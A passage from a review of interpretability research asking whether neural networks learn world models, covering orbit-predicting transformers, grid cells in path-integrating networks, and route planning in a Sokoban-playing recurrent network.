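The second negative finding concerned what a network can learn next. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, start from the idea that people who understand a system can draw sensible conclusions from a few new observations. A network with a world model should do the same, so its guesses should depend on the state of the system. They call their test an *inductive bias probe*, after the term for a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, it retrains the network:

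1. Choose the world model to test for, such as the board in Othello.
2. Make a small dataset that gives each state an arbitrary label. In Othello, every board gets a 0 or a 1 at random, so two games that reach the same board get the same label.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset, meaning that training continues on the new task and changes the weights.
4. Let the copy predict labels for inputs it has not seen.
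5. Repeat with 100 datasets and compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

The comparison gives two scores:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer that started from random weights and was trained only on the small datasets scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the earlier Othello training seemed not to have helped.

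Another experiment in the same study makes that hard to accept, because the network trained on Othello had clearly learned something that helped it with a new task. When the researchers fine-tuned both networks to identify which colour had more discs on the board, that network was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%.

The low scores may be better explained by which boards the network groups together. The network was more likely to give two different boards the same label if they allowed the same next moves (the score for distinguishing them was 0.46, against 0.63 for boards with different legal moves). Vafa and colleagues take this as a sign that the network recovers only enough of the board to find the legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the taxi network, but the intersections within each group could still be distinguished. Grouping by legal moves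 therefore does not show that the more detailed information is missing.

### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical force law

For the result that attracted most attention, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its R² was above 0.9999, though a high R² is easy to reach here because planets move little between observations. Always repeating the last position would explain about 99.8% of the variation within an orbit. The network's average squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than this rule's, and its predictions remained accurate 100 steps ahead.

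Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star from their masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r between them:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues first ran the inductive bias probe, using labels computed from the masses, relative positions and velocities. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones. They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force. For our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly.

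Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from a simple predictor that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and averaged the two most similar known cases, so the task was feasible for a predictor with access to the state. Simpler data with two bodies of similar mass did not help the transformer.

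### Bins, noise and memory

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to choices in the network's design, starting with how the transformer received its coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous numbers but got better results by dividing each axis into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and treating every bin as a separate token. Each token started with a random vector, so at first the vectors of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of bins on opposite sides of the solar system.

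Training only partly repaired this. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes on the released network to read each bin's coordinate from its vector. The probes reached an R² of about 0.86 on both axes, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without accurate positions cannot compute distances, and so cannot compute gravity. This goes a little too far, since the network predicts positions very precisely and must therefore tell neighbouring bins apart somewhere. They acknowledge that the map could be stored nonlinearly, but it is still a poor starting point for computing 1/r².

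They then measured what a good map requires by training small transformers on simple waves. With D training tokens and V bins, the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

If the number of bins doubles, keeping the map equally good therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data. At the scale of the original study, using fewer bins helped much more than adding data, though very wide bins make predictions coarse.

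Continuous coordinates avoid the problem, but they let errors build up. When a network generates an orbit step by step, each small error becomes part of the input for the next step, and planets soon fall into the sun or fly off. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to handle imperfect input. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins at every dataset size. Without noise, they were less accurate than bins on large datasets, which would explain why Vafa and colleagues chose bins.

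Better coordinates still did not lead to Newton's law. For that, Liu and colleagues had to shorten the network's memory. Given small time steps Δt, a planet's next position depends only on its last two:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + Δt² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. A network that sees only two positions has to work out the bend from the current position, which amounts to computing the gravitational force. With 100 positions, it sees enough of the orbit to fit an ellipse and follow that instead. This doesn't require knowing the force, and Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them.

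Linear probes matched this reasoning:

| Positions the network can see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Windows of intermediate length gave intermediate results. Models with the longer window also predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so Kepler's method is better here if prediction is the only goal.

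These results are less complete than the contrast between Kepler and Newton suggests. Liu and colleagues report no baseline score for the probes, and they gave every star the same mass. The force then depends only on the planet's position, so even a score of 0.9 may reflect little more than a good representation of position. The two-position solution would also fail on the original data, where the stars' masses varied, because two positions are not enough to determine the mass. The experiments included no interventions, so it is unclear whether either network uses the quantities the probes found.

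### Whether fine-tuning destroys the evidence

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) attribute the negative result to the test rather than the network. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained weights unchanged and used a linear probe to read the force. The probe's predictions correlated above 0.90 with the true values, even for kinds of systems absent from training. With tests that retrain the network, the correlation could drop to about 0.05. After fine-tuning, the deeper layers had discarded quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass.

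Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more in its original training than it did. Using a simulated supernova, Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning gave accurate results for a network that had failed to learn the original prediction task, presumably because the network learned the answer during fine-tuning.

This is a good reason not to read a failed inductive bias probe as proof that the information is absent. But Vafa and colleagues set out to measure how a network behaves when it learns something new, and the objection is weaker against that. If the network holds information about the force but fine-tuning overwrites it instead of building on it, the network still does not generalise the way a physicist would.

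### Measurements and inferences

The measurements on the original networks have largely held up. Beckmann and colleagues reran the compression test on the random-walk taxi network and got 0.52, close to the original 0.50. Liu and colleagues found another defect in the released orbit network, and Internò and colleagues also saw the force predictions fail after fine-tuning.

The inferences have held up less well. Later work showed that impossible routes don't imply an incoherent internal map in the taxi network trained on random walks. The claim that this network navigates unreliably still holds, as does the case against a coherent map in the two networks trained on efficient routes.

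Later work on orbits narrowed the original conclusion. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said that "even for something like basic mechanics" there seems to be a long way to go. One transformer with 7,000 bins and a long memory is too little evidence for such a broad statement about what these networks can learn, since a few design changes produced much clearer representations of force. But Liu and colleagues made the most important change, the two-position window, because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Their results therefore support a more modest version of the original claim, that accurate prediction does not by itself lead a transformer to the law that generated the data. The results also don't show that the redesigned network would pass the test the original failed. Testing that would require fine-tuning the short-memory network on forces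 and checking whether its predictions follow 1/r².

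## Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

Liu and colleagues got a clear representation of force from their orbit network only after choosing a design with Newton's law in mind. Researchers were already debating the same problem in networks that track their own position. Since 2018, they have reported that such networks develop units resembling the grid cells neuroscientists had already found in the brain, but they disagree about whether these units come from the task or from design choices.

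A grid cell is a neuron in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that feeds into the hippocampus. As an animal moves around a room, each grid cell fires at many spots that form a triangular lattice, also called hexagonal because each spot has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells are grouped into modules. Lattices in the same module have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. The spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next. Place cells, which are in the hippocampus, fire at one or several spots with no regular pattern.

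Grid cells are thought to serve *path integration*, which means tracking position by adding up one's own movements. An animal that walks 3 metres east and 4 metres north can work out, even in the dark, that its starting point is 5 metres away. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026), a review of grid-cell theory, explains how a lattice would help. Within a module, the active cell and the animal's next step determine which cell should become active next, and this rule is the same everywhere in the room. One module cannot distinguish spots one lattice spacing apart, but several modules with different spacings can.

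### Two claims from 2018

*Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (Cueva and Wei, 2018) trained a network of 100 recurrently connected units to output an animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction at each step. Some units became active at regularly spaced spots in the arena. These spots tended to form rectangular lattices in a square arena and more triangular ones in triangular and hexagonal arenas. Real grid cells usually keep a triangular lattice even in square rooms, but Cueva and Wei pointed out that laboratory rats have also lived in rooms of other shapes.

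Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, reported a closer match. Their network moved through a simulated square room 2.2 metres wide and had to output the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. The layer just before the output had 512 units, and the researchers silenced a random half of them at each training step, a technique called dropout. In this layer, 129 units (25%) resembled grid cells. Their grid spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm, each about 1.5 times the last, much as in rodents. The researchers retrained the network 100 times and found grid-like units every time, on average 23% of the layer. These units did not appear without dropout or a similar technique, but Banino and colleagues concluded that they emerge "in a generic network trained to path integrate".

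They then built this network into an agent that learned to find goals in virtual mazes. When the agent reached a goal, it stored the layer's activity at that spot. A second network later used the stored activity and the current activity to choose the agent's movements. When the researchers replaced the stored activity with activity from a random location, the agent went straight to that location and circled it. The agent reached goals more often than a human expert, and took shortcuts as soon as they opened.

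The replacement experiment is good evidence that the agent uses the layer's activity as a record of where the goal is. But any code that differs from place to place could serve this purpose, whether or not it forms a lattice. Silencing the most grid-like units was a more specific test, and it harmed navigation more than silencing other units did. According to DeepMind's announcement, *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Kumaran and colleagues, 2018), silencing these units also made the agent's representation of the goal's distance and direction less accurate.

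### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how often networks trained on path integration develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, training method, random seed and how the target output encodes position. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90% learned to track position, but only about 10% of those had anything like a grid cell. The criterion was lenient, since a network needed only one unit with a high grid score (a measure of six-fold symmetry).

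The 10% is not the chance that a typical network develops grid cells. It depends on which designs the researchers tried, and they concentrated on designs similar to those that had produced grid cells before. A better guide is the choice that made the most difference, which was the target:

| Target | What the outputs report | Grid-like units |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian | x and y coordinates | No |
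| Polar | Distance and angle from a fixed point | No |
| Gaussian | Place cells, each most active at one spot and less active further away | No |
| Difference of Gaussians | The same, minus a wider bump, so that each spot has a ring of negative activity around it | Rarely |
| Difference of softmaxes | A similar shape, with each bump first rescaled across all place cells | Often, at suitable widths |

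The sweep did not include Cueva and Wei's training algorithm, so the result for Cartesian targets is not an exact retest of their work. For the difference-of-Gaussians target, Schaeffer and colleagues searched the range of settings in which theory predicts grids. Only one of 1,086 runs scored as high as networks with the softmax target, and two runs with the same settings but different random seeds did poorly.

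Even with the best target, each network developed only one module of grid cells. Its spacing depended on the width the researchers chose for the place cells, so the networks do not predict the spacing of real grid cells. Real place cells also vary in size and often fire at several spots. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells these properties, the networks still tracked position accurately but had no grid cells.

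### How the target nearly builds in the lattice

The network computes each place-cell output as a weighted sum of its units, so the most useful units are those that represent the strongest patterns in the targets. If the place cells' firing fields all have the same shape and cover the room evenly, these patterns are waves across the floor, much like the waves that Karkada and colleagues derived for place names. The shape of the firing fields determines which wavelengths are strongest.

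Take a place cell whose activity at distance d from its centre is a narrow bump minus a wider one:

activity = a × exp(−d² / 2σ²) − b × exp(−d² / 2τ²), with τ > σ

Along one dimension, the strength of a wave with spatial frequency k (higher k means a shorter wavelength) is proportional to

aσ × exp(−σ²k² / 2) − bτ × exp(−τ²k² / 2)

Without the second bump (b = 0), the strength is greatest at k = 0, which is a uniform level of activity with no pattern. The second bump mostly cancels the long waves. If bτ³ is larger than aσ³, this creates a peak at a particular frequency:

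k² = 2 / (τ² − σ²) × ln(bτ³ / aσ³)

One wavelength is then strongest in the place cells, and it sets the spacing of the grid. But b must not be too large, or the uniform level becomes strong again, with a negative sign. If a = b and τ = 2σ, the uniform level has strength aσ, while the wave at the peak reaches only 0.375aσ. Earlier papers had described targets with equal amplitudes, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the accompanying code used the difference of softmaxes. Networks they trained on the targets as described did not develop grids.

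Waves of the favoured length can run in any direction across a floor. Two waves at right angles add up to a square lattice, and three waves 60 degrees apart add up to a triangular one. If activity cannot be negative, the triangular lattice has an advantage. The sum of two waves ranges from −2 to 2, so a unit must add 2 to keep its activity from going negative. The sum of three waves has a higher peak, 3, and falls only to −1.5, so the unit needs to add only 1.5. Dorrell and Whittington credit Dordek and colleagues with an explanation of this kind.

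The shape of the simulated place cells and the requirement that activity not be negative are enough to favour a triangular lattice and set its spacing, and neither involves movement. The training target does not itself contain the lattice, because each simulated place cell has a single peak.

### The reply and the answer to it

In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) argue the other side. They had introduced the targets with a negative ring, and their theory treats these targets as part of the explanation. They compared three kinds of network. All three developed square grids when the place cells were broad and had no negative ring, irregular patterns when the ring was added, and hexagonal grids when activity was also constrained to be non-negative. Sorscher and colleagues call these constraints simple and biologically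 plausible. But one of the three networks did not path-integrate, so their own results show that hexagonal grids do not require path integration.

They also re-examined the 2018 networks and found that the units of Banino and colleagues had no higher grid scores than smoothed random noise. Like a baseline for a probe score, smoothed noise shows how grid-like a map can look without any grid. Banino and colleagues had compared their units with maps with shuffled firing fields, which were evidently easier to beat. When Sorscher and colleagues removed a wall of the training room and let the simulated animal walk past it, the network usually stopped updating its estimate of the animal's position.

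Sorscher and colleagues also replied directly to *No Free Lunch* in 2022. Their critics describe the reply in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023). Sorscher and colleagues argued that the theory already accounted for the critics' results. They reported that grids were robust to changes in the place cells' width, but they tested only widths from 11 to 13 cm. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested widths from 8 to 20 cm in networks of the same size, the grids were again highly sensitive to the width.

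The reply also included code that produced square lattices from Gaussian place cells. The lattices disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout or changed the learning rate, although the network still tracked position well. They also found that non-negative activity raised the scores for square lattices more than for hexagonal ones, whereas the theory predicts that it favours hexagonal ones.

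Both sides agree that the training targets matter and disagree mainly about whether the required targets are natural. The critics have the better case on this point. Dorrell and Whittington do not consider the need for fine-tuning fatal, since the brain could use the right settings. They see a more serious problem in the simulated place cells, because nobody has observed real place cells with the required negative ring. Xue-Xin Wei, who co-wrote one of the 2018 papers, later worked on a team that obtained lattices from Gaussian place cells only after adding another constraint.

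Supporters also argued that these networks predict recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice do. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units. Schaeffer and colleagues found that networks whose units had more varied activity scored higher, and a weighted sum of more varied activity can fit a wider range of recordings. They call this evidence preliminary, but it is a reason not to take a high score as proof that a network works like the brain.

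### Grids without path integration

The converse question is whether grids can occur without path integration. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reported grid-like maps in a network without memory, which estimated its location from single images. *Learning Grid Cells by Predictive Coding* (Tang, Barron and Bogacz, 2024) ran a cleaner test using predictive coding, a learning method in which each connection changes using only signals available nearby. This is more realistic for a brain than the usual training algorithm.

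Tang and colleagues' network learned to path-integrate and developed hexagonal grids when trained with the softmax target. They then trained a version without velocity input. It tracked position worse than a rule that always guesses the starting point, but its grid scores were about as high as before. When they restored the velocity input and switched to Gaussian place cells, the network path-integrated well but the hexagonal grids disappeared. The first result shows that path integration is not necessary for grid cells, and the second shows that it is not sufficient, although Tang and colleagues conclude from the first result that it is not sufficient.

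Path integration may still explain how grid cells are organised. Dorrell and Whittington report that models that only encode position can produce hexagonal lattices, but the lattices fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees apart. Adding path integration aligns them, as in a real module. Only two models, one by Dorrell and colleagues and one by Schaeffer and colleagues, form several modules without having them built in. Both combine path integration with a training goal that stops rewarding the network for separating positions that are already easy to tell apart. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are an efficient code for position that also makes path integration easy. Their own theory is among those they review, but their argument rests on results from several groups.

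Two studies of ordinary recurrent networks by Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues cast doubt on the claim that trained networks use their grid cells. They found that units active in parallel bands seem to do the path integration, and that the networks can track position without their grid cells. In Chu and colleagues' explanation, the bands split the task into two one-dimensional problems by tracking movement along two directions, and the network builds grids from the bands because the target rewards grids. In the leading models of the brain, by contrast, grid cells are essential to the computation.

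### A model without place-cell targets

*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, May 2026) addresses the objection about targets in the most direct way, by removing place cells from them. Its network of 2,048 units receives noisy, incomplete sensory input along with the animal's speed and turns, and predicts the next sensory input. Each unit only excites or only inhibits others, as most neurons do. The network developed 58 grid-like units and 307 place-like ones.

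This removes the most obvious way of building in the lattice, but the result still depends on the design. When Wang and colleagues let units both excite and inhibit, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3. The number also varied widely with the random seed. It averaged 30 over ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 19, so the main example's 58 is almost twice the average. The number of place-like units hardly changed across runs (an average of 299, with a standard deviation of 5).

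Wang and colleagues also trained networks with 1,000 combinations of noise, input masking and decay speed. They write in their summary that both kinds of cell coexist across these networks, but grid-like patterns failed to appear when much of the input was masked. For this sweep they lowered the grid-score threshold from 0.3 to 0.1, which would have raised the number of grid cells counted in the main network from 58 to 542. The sweep is therefore better evidence for loosely periodic units than for proper grid cells.

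### What many training runs can show

Later studies have overturned the claim that learning to path-integrate is enough to produce grid cells. They still support the narrower claim that networks can develop hexagonal units if their training goal and constraints favour them. Researchers have an unusually good understanding of why this happens, at least for networks trained on place-cell targets. It is less clear whether networks use these units. Banino and colleagues' agent did use the layer that contained them, but the later studies give reason to doubt that the units were grid cells.

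Studying one network closely can show what it represents and whether it uses that representation, but not which design choices the representation depends on. Retraining with new random seeds helps only partly. The 100 networks of Banino and colleagues all had the same dropout and the same kind of target, so their agreement could not show that these choices mattered. The larger sweep varied those choices, and thousands of the resulting networks tracked position without grid cells, so the task does not require grid cells.

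A sweep detects only what its score measures. The networks without grid cells must also represent position somehow, and a low grid score does not show how. Nearly all of them might share some structure less specific than a lattice. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect networks and brains to share the general quantities that a task requires more often than the firing patterns of single cells.

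## Sokoban: planning in a network trained without a planner

The world models discussed so far describe a present state, such as the discs on a board or the position of a taxi. A network that plans also needs information about its future moves. Researchers have found such information in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and follow-up work has mostly strengthened the finding.

Sokoban takes place on a grid of walls and floor. The player moves up, down, left or right and pushes a box by walking into it, if the square behind the box is free. To solve a level, the player must get every box onto a target. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there for good, and a box against a wall can only slide along it. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable long before this becomes apparent. The standard levels have four boxes in an area of 8 by 8 squares.

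### A memory shaped like the board

Programs that plan usually have a planner built in. MuZero, for example, has a learned model that predicts the consequences of moves and a search procedure that uses the model to compare sequences of moves. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could learn to plan without either. They used model-free reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The network earned 10 points for solving a Sokoban level and 1 for getting a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a little for every step.

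The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The main version has three layers, each with a memory that holds 32 numbers for every square of the level. The first numbers of all the squares form one *channel*, the second numbers another, and so on, so a channel is like a map with one value per square. A layer updates each square from the 3×3 patch around it, using the same weights, called a *kernel*, everywhere on the grid. Each layer also receives the picture of the level and a rough summary of the whole grid.

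Before each move, the three layers run in sequence three times, and the output of the third layer feeds back into the first. Each pass through the three layers is called a *tick*. The network therefore performs nine computation steps per move, and its memory carries over to the next move. A small MLP at the end turns the memory into probabilities for the four directions.

### Evidence from behaviour

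Guez and colleagues judged whether the network plans by its behavior rather than its internal workings. As signs of planning, they looked for good results on unfamiliar levels, learning from little data, and better play with more time to compute.

After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of new levels. I2A, a network designed to simulate futures, solved 84%. When the DRC was trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a version with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points. When the researchers raised the number of boxes from four to seven, the DRC's performance fell by 3.5%.

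To test whether more time helped, they made the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that it received the same picture repeatedly. The solve rate rose by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker network had failed ten times. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the same design from scratch. They found the original results hard to replicate but eventually matched them for the main version, and measured a gain of 4.7% from six such *thinking steps*.

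Good rules of thumb could also explain the first two signs. The thinking steps are better evidence because the picture stays the same during them, so any improvement has to come from further computation. But they don't show what the network is computing.

### Reading future moves from the memory

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC and looked for two pieces of information at every square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either label could also be "never". The correct labels depend on how the network goes on to play, so the researchers let it finish each level and then labelled the earlier positions. Their linear probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square.

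The memory probes did far better than probes that saw the same square of the picture, but that is a weak baseline because one square of the picture contains almost no information about the routes around it. A more informative comparison came from widening the view to a 3×3 patch. This helped the picture probes a lot but the memory probes hardly at all, which suggests that the network collects the information about each square's future at that square.

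The readings across the whole board form connected routes from boxes to targets. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, several routes grow at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Some bad routes disappear. In one level, the first route went through a corridor that the player would have blocked by pushing the box into it, and a longer route replaced the first within a few ticks. Bush and colleagues conclude that the procedure resembles a bidirectional search.

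Selected examples can mislead, but two broader measurements fit this account. The probes' scores rose from tick to tick while the agent stood still. During training, thinking steps began to help the network at about the time the probes began to work.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues applied similar probes to their own DRC, on levels that are much harder to solve greedily. Their probe for boxes correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

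### Changing the plan

To find out whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without any intervention, the network takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and its vector for the right direction at the start of the long one:

new g = g + w

Here g is the list of 32 numbers for a square and w is the probe's vector for the desired answer. An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, the researchers used random vectors of similar length.

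| Layer changed | Player's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls varied widely from one random vector to the next, so the exact differences are uncertain in most rows. The result is clearest for box routes in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked.

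These were handmade levels, with 25 designs of each type that the researchers rotated and mirrored. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on 24,000 data points from difficult standard levels. Simply adding the probe's vector was not enough there, so they adjusted the size of the change:

new h = h + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − h · p)

This raises the reading of a probe with weights p to a chosen value α, unless the reading is already higher. The box moved in the new direction in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failed changes would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without causing such a dead end, the rate was 82.5%, though this count is generous because it allows three attempts. For the player's own direction, the corresponding rates were 7.1% and 20.7%, so the plan seems to consist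 mainly of the boxes' routes.

When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually found a better plan and followed it. It therefore keeps revising its plan during play.

### Walking in circles

The network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps. They proposed that training favours cycles because these give the network more ticks of computation before a push it cannot undo.

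Several experiments support this. Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the network then made the same moves as it had after the cycle, for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than walking. The smaller the penalty, the more often these versions stood still, while the total number of steps spent in cycles or standing still hardly changed.

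The probe readings also improved faster during cycles (0.96 points per step) than at other times (0.60). This is weaker evidence, because the readings were worse at the start of a cycle (an F1 of 51% compared with 68%) and so had more room to improve.

The cycles help explain the original result about thinking time. The network solved some levels only when given six thinking steps. Without those steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early on these levels.

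### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) showed that the plan can be seen without a probe. In 20 of the 96 channels across the three layers, a high value on a square means that the player will push a box from there in a particular direction. Another 10 do the same for the player's steps, and 29 combine several directions. The paper calls these 59 the *path channels*.

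Since the channels hold the plan, the kernels that connect them show how the network builds it:

1. Kernels that respond to the picture start the routes. In a channel for pushes to the right, they activate a few squares to the right of a box and a few squares to the left of a target.
2. Extension kernels lengthen the routes. A box pushed right lands on the next square to the right, so one kernel copies the activity to that square. A mirrored kernel works backward from the target.
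3. Weaker kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which produces turns. Because they are weaker, routes tend to go straight until something stops them.
4. Obstacles produce negative values. The extension kernels carry these back along the route, which erases its last squares and lets a different route grow.
5. If two routes leave a square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one is active.
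6. The route of the box passes to the player's channels, shifted by one square because the player stands behind the box. Other channels then pick out the player's next step.

Leaving out several details of the memory, the update for R, the activity for "push right" on one square, looks roughly like this:

new R = squash(k·R + a·R_left + b·R_right + c·T + start − obstacle − d·(U + D + L))

R_left and R_right are the activities for "push right" on the neighbouring squares, so a extends routes forward and b extends them backward. T stands for turns from other directions, and c is smaller than a and b. U, D and L are the competing directions on the same square. The squash function keeps the result within fixed limits.

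Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The network stores the later push in separate long-term channels, which the competition between directions does not affect. After the first push, the activity representing the later push moves to the short-term channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested parts of this account by intervening on the network. In one level, the network drew a route into a wall and then erased it. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the network drew the route through the wall instead. Over 512 levels, this change prevented the erasure in 85% of cases when made in long-term channels, but in only 49% when made in short-term channels, where negative values also have other functions. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the kernels that connect "down" and "right" left both routes active.

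The account also suggested a fix for the network's failures on large levels. The network was trained on small levels, and on large ones the activity fades before a route is complete. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the memory by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25×25 squares without further training, where it had previously failed above 15×15. Larger factors could trap the routes in loops.

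### How much of the network this explains

When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The path channels therefore hold most, but not all, of the long-term information.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the earlier probes had picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan. The evidence for this is thin for boxes, where changing the box channels redirected the network in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the probe. The difference is much larger for the player's steps (53.2% compared with 20.7%). The channels that pick out the next step have the highest scores, close to 100%, but they feed almost directly into the output.

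The researchers could not interpret 21 channels. They also cannot explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the chosen route. Switching between boxes matters a great deal in Sokoban, because boxes block each other and the order of pushes can determine whether a level is solvable. The account explains how the network chooses a route for one box much better than how it coordinates four.

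### Whether this counts as search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not do this. They could not find a representation of a plan's value, and the thinking time a level needed was unrelated to how many positions the standard search algorithm A* examined.

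The 2025 study revised part of this conclusion. The network can hold two routes for the same box at once, erase a dead end and settle on one of the alternatives, but it is less clear that it evaluates them in the sense of the definition. Taufeeque and colleagues set up the network's memory with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network therefore seems to prefer short routes because it usually completes them sooner, not because it compares their lengths.

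The researchers compare the channel activity to a value function, an estimate of how much reward to expect. They also call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that internally optimises for a goal. Their experiments better support a more modest description, in which the network grows many routes in parallel, removes those that hit obstacles and keeps whichever becomes strongest first. This is search over alternative routes, but nothing in the account resembles MuZero's comparison of predicted future positions.

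### One design and one game

Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and extension kernels in four more DRCs trained from different random starts, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run. Most of the four also had the competition between directions.

The planning may depend heavily on the network's design, however. The DRC stores information separately for each square and uses the same kernels everywhere, so once it learns a rule for extending a route, the rule applies to the whole board. Othello-GPT has no such feature, and the rule researchers traced in it works in only one column. When Guez and colleagues replaced the DRC's grid-shaped memory with an ordinary one, the network solved only 74% of levels. A simple network with ordinary memory also gained nothing from thinking steps.

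Bush and colleagues report preliminary results for a ResNet, a deep network without memory. Probes for box routes became more accurate up to about the tenth layer, and probes for the player's route up to about the sixteenth, as if the network refined its plan from layer to layer instead of from tick to tick. Interventions also worked in the ResNet, especially in the first layer. Consistent with this, *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports that Sokoban networks with memory did best with two to four layers, while those without memory were still improving at 16. But the kernel-by-kernel explanation covers only the DRC.

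The evidence from other games is thinner. In a simplified version of Pac-Man, Bush and colleagues at first found little sign that a DRC represented the player's future route. Probes limited to the next 16 steps worked better but still scored fairly low, and the researchers suspect that they had not found the quantities the network uses. Others have reported look-ahead in a chess network, but that network has a different design and may work differently.

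### Why the claim grew stronger

Guez and colleagues' claim about the network's planning behaviour has held up in three later tests. Researchers found that the network's memory contained future moves, that changing those moves redirected the network, and that its kernels showed a way to build a route. The mechanism also reappeared after retraining. Grid cells, by contrast, mostly disappeared when researchers varied the training targets, though nobody has varied the DRC's design on that scale.

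The network was also unusually easy to study. It has only 1.29 million parameters, and its memory is laid out like the board, so researchers knew where to look for a route and could recognise one.

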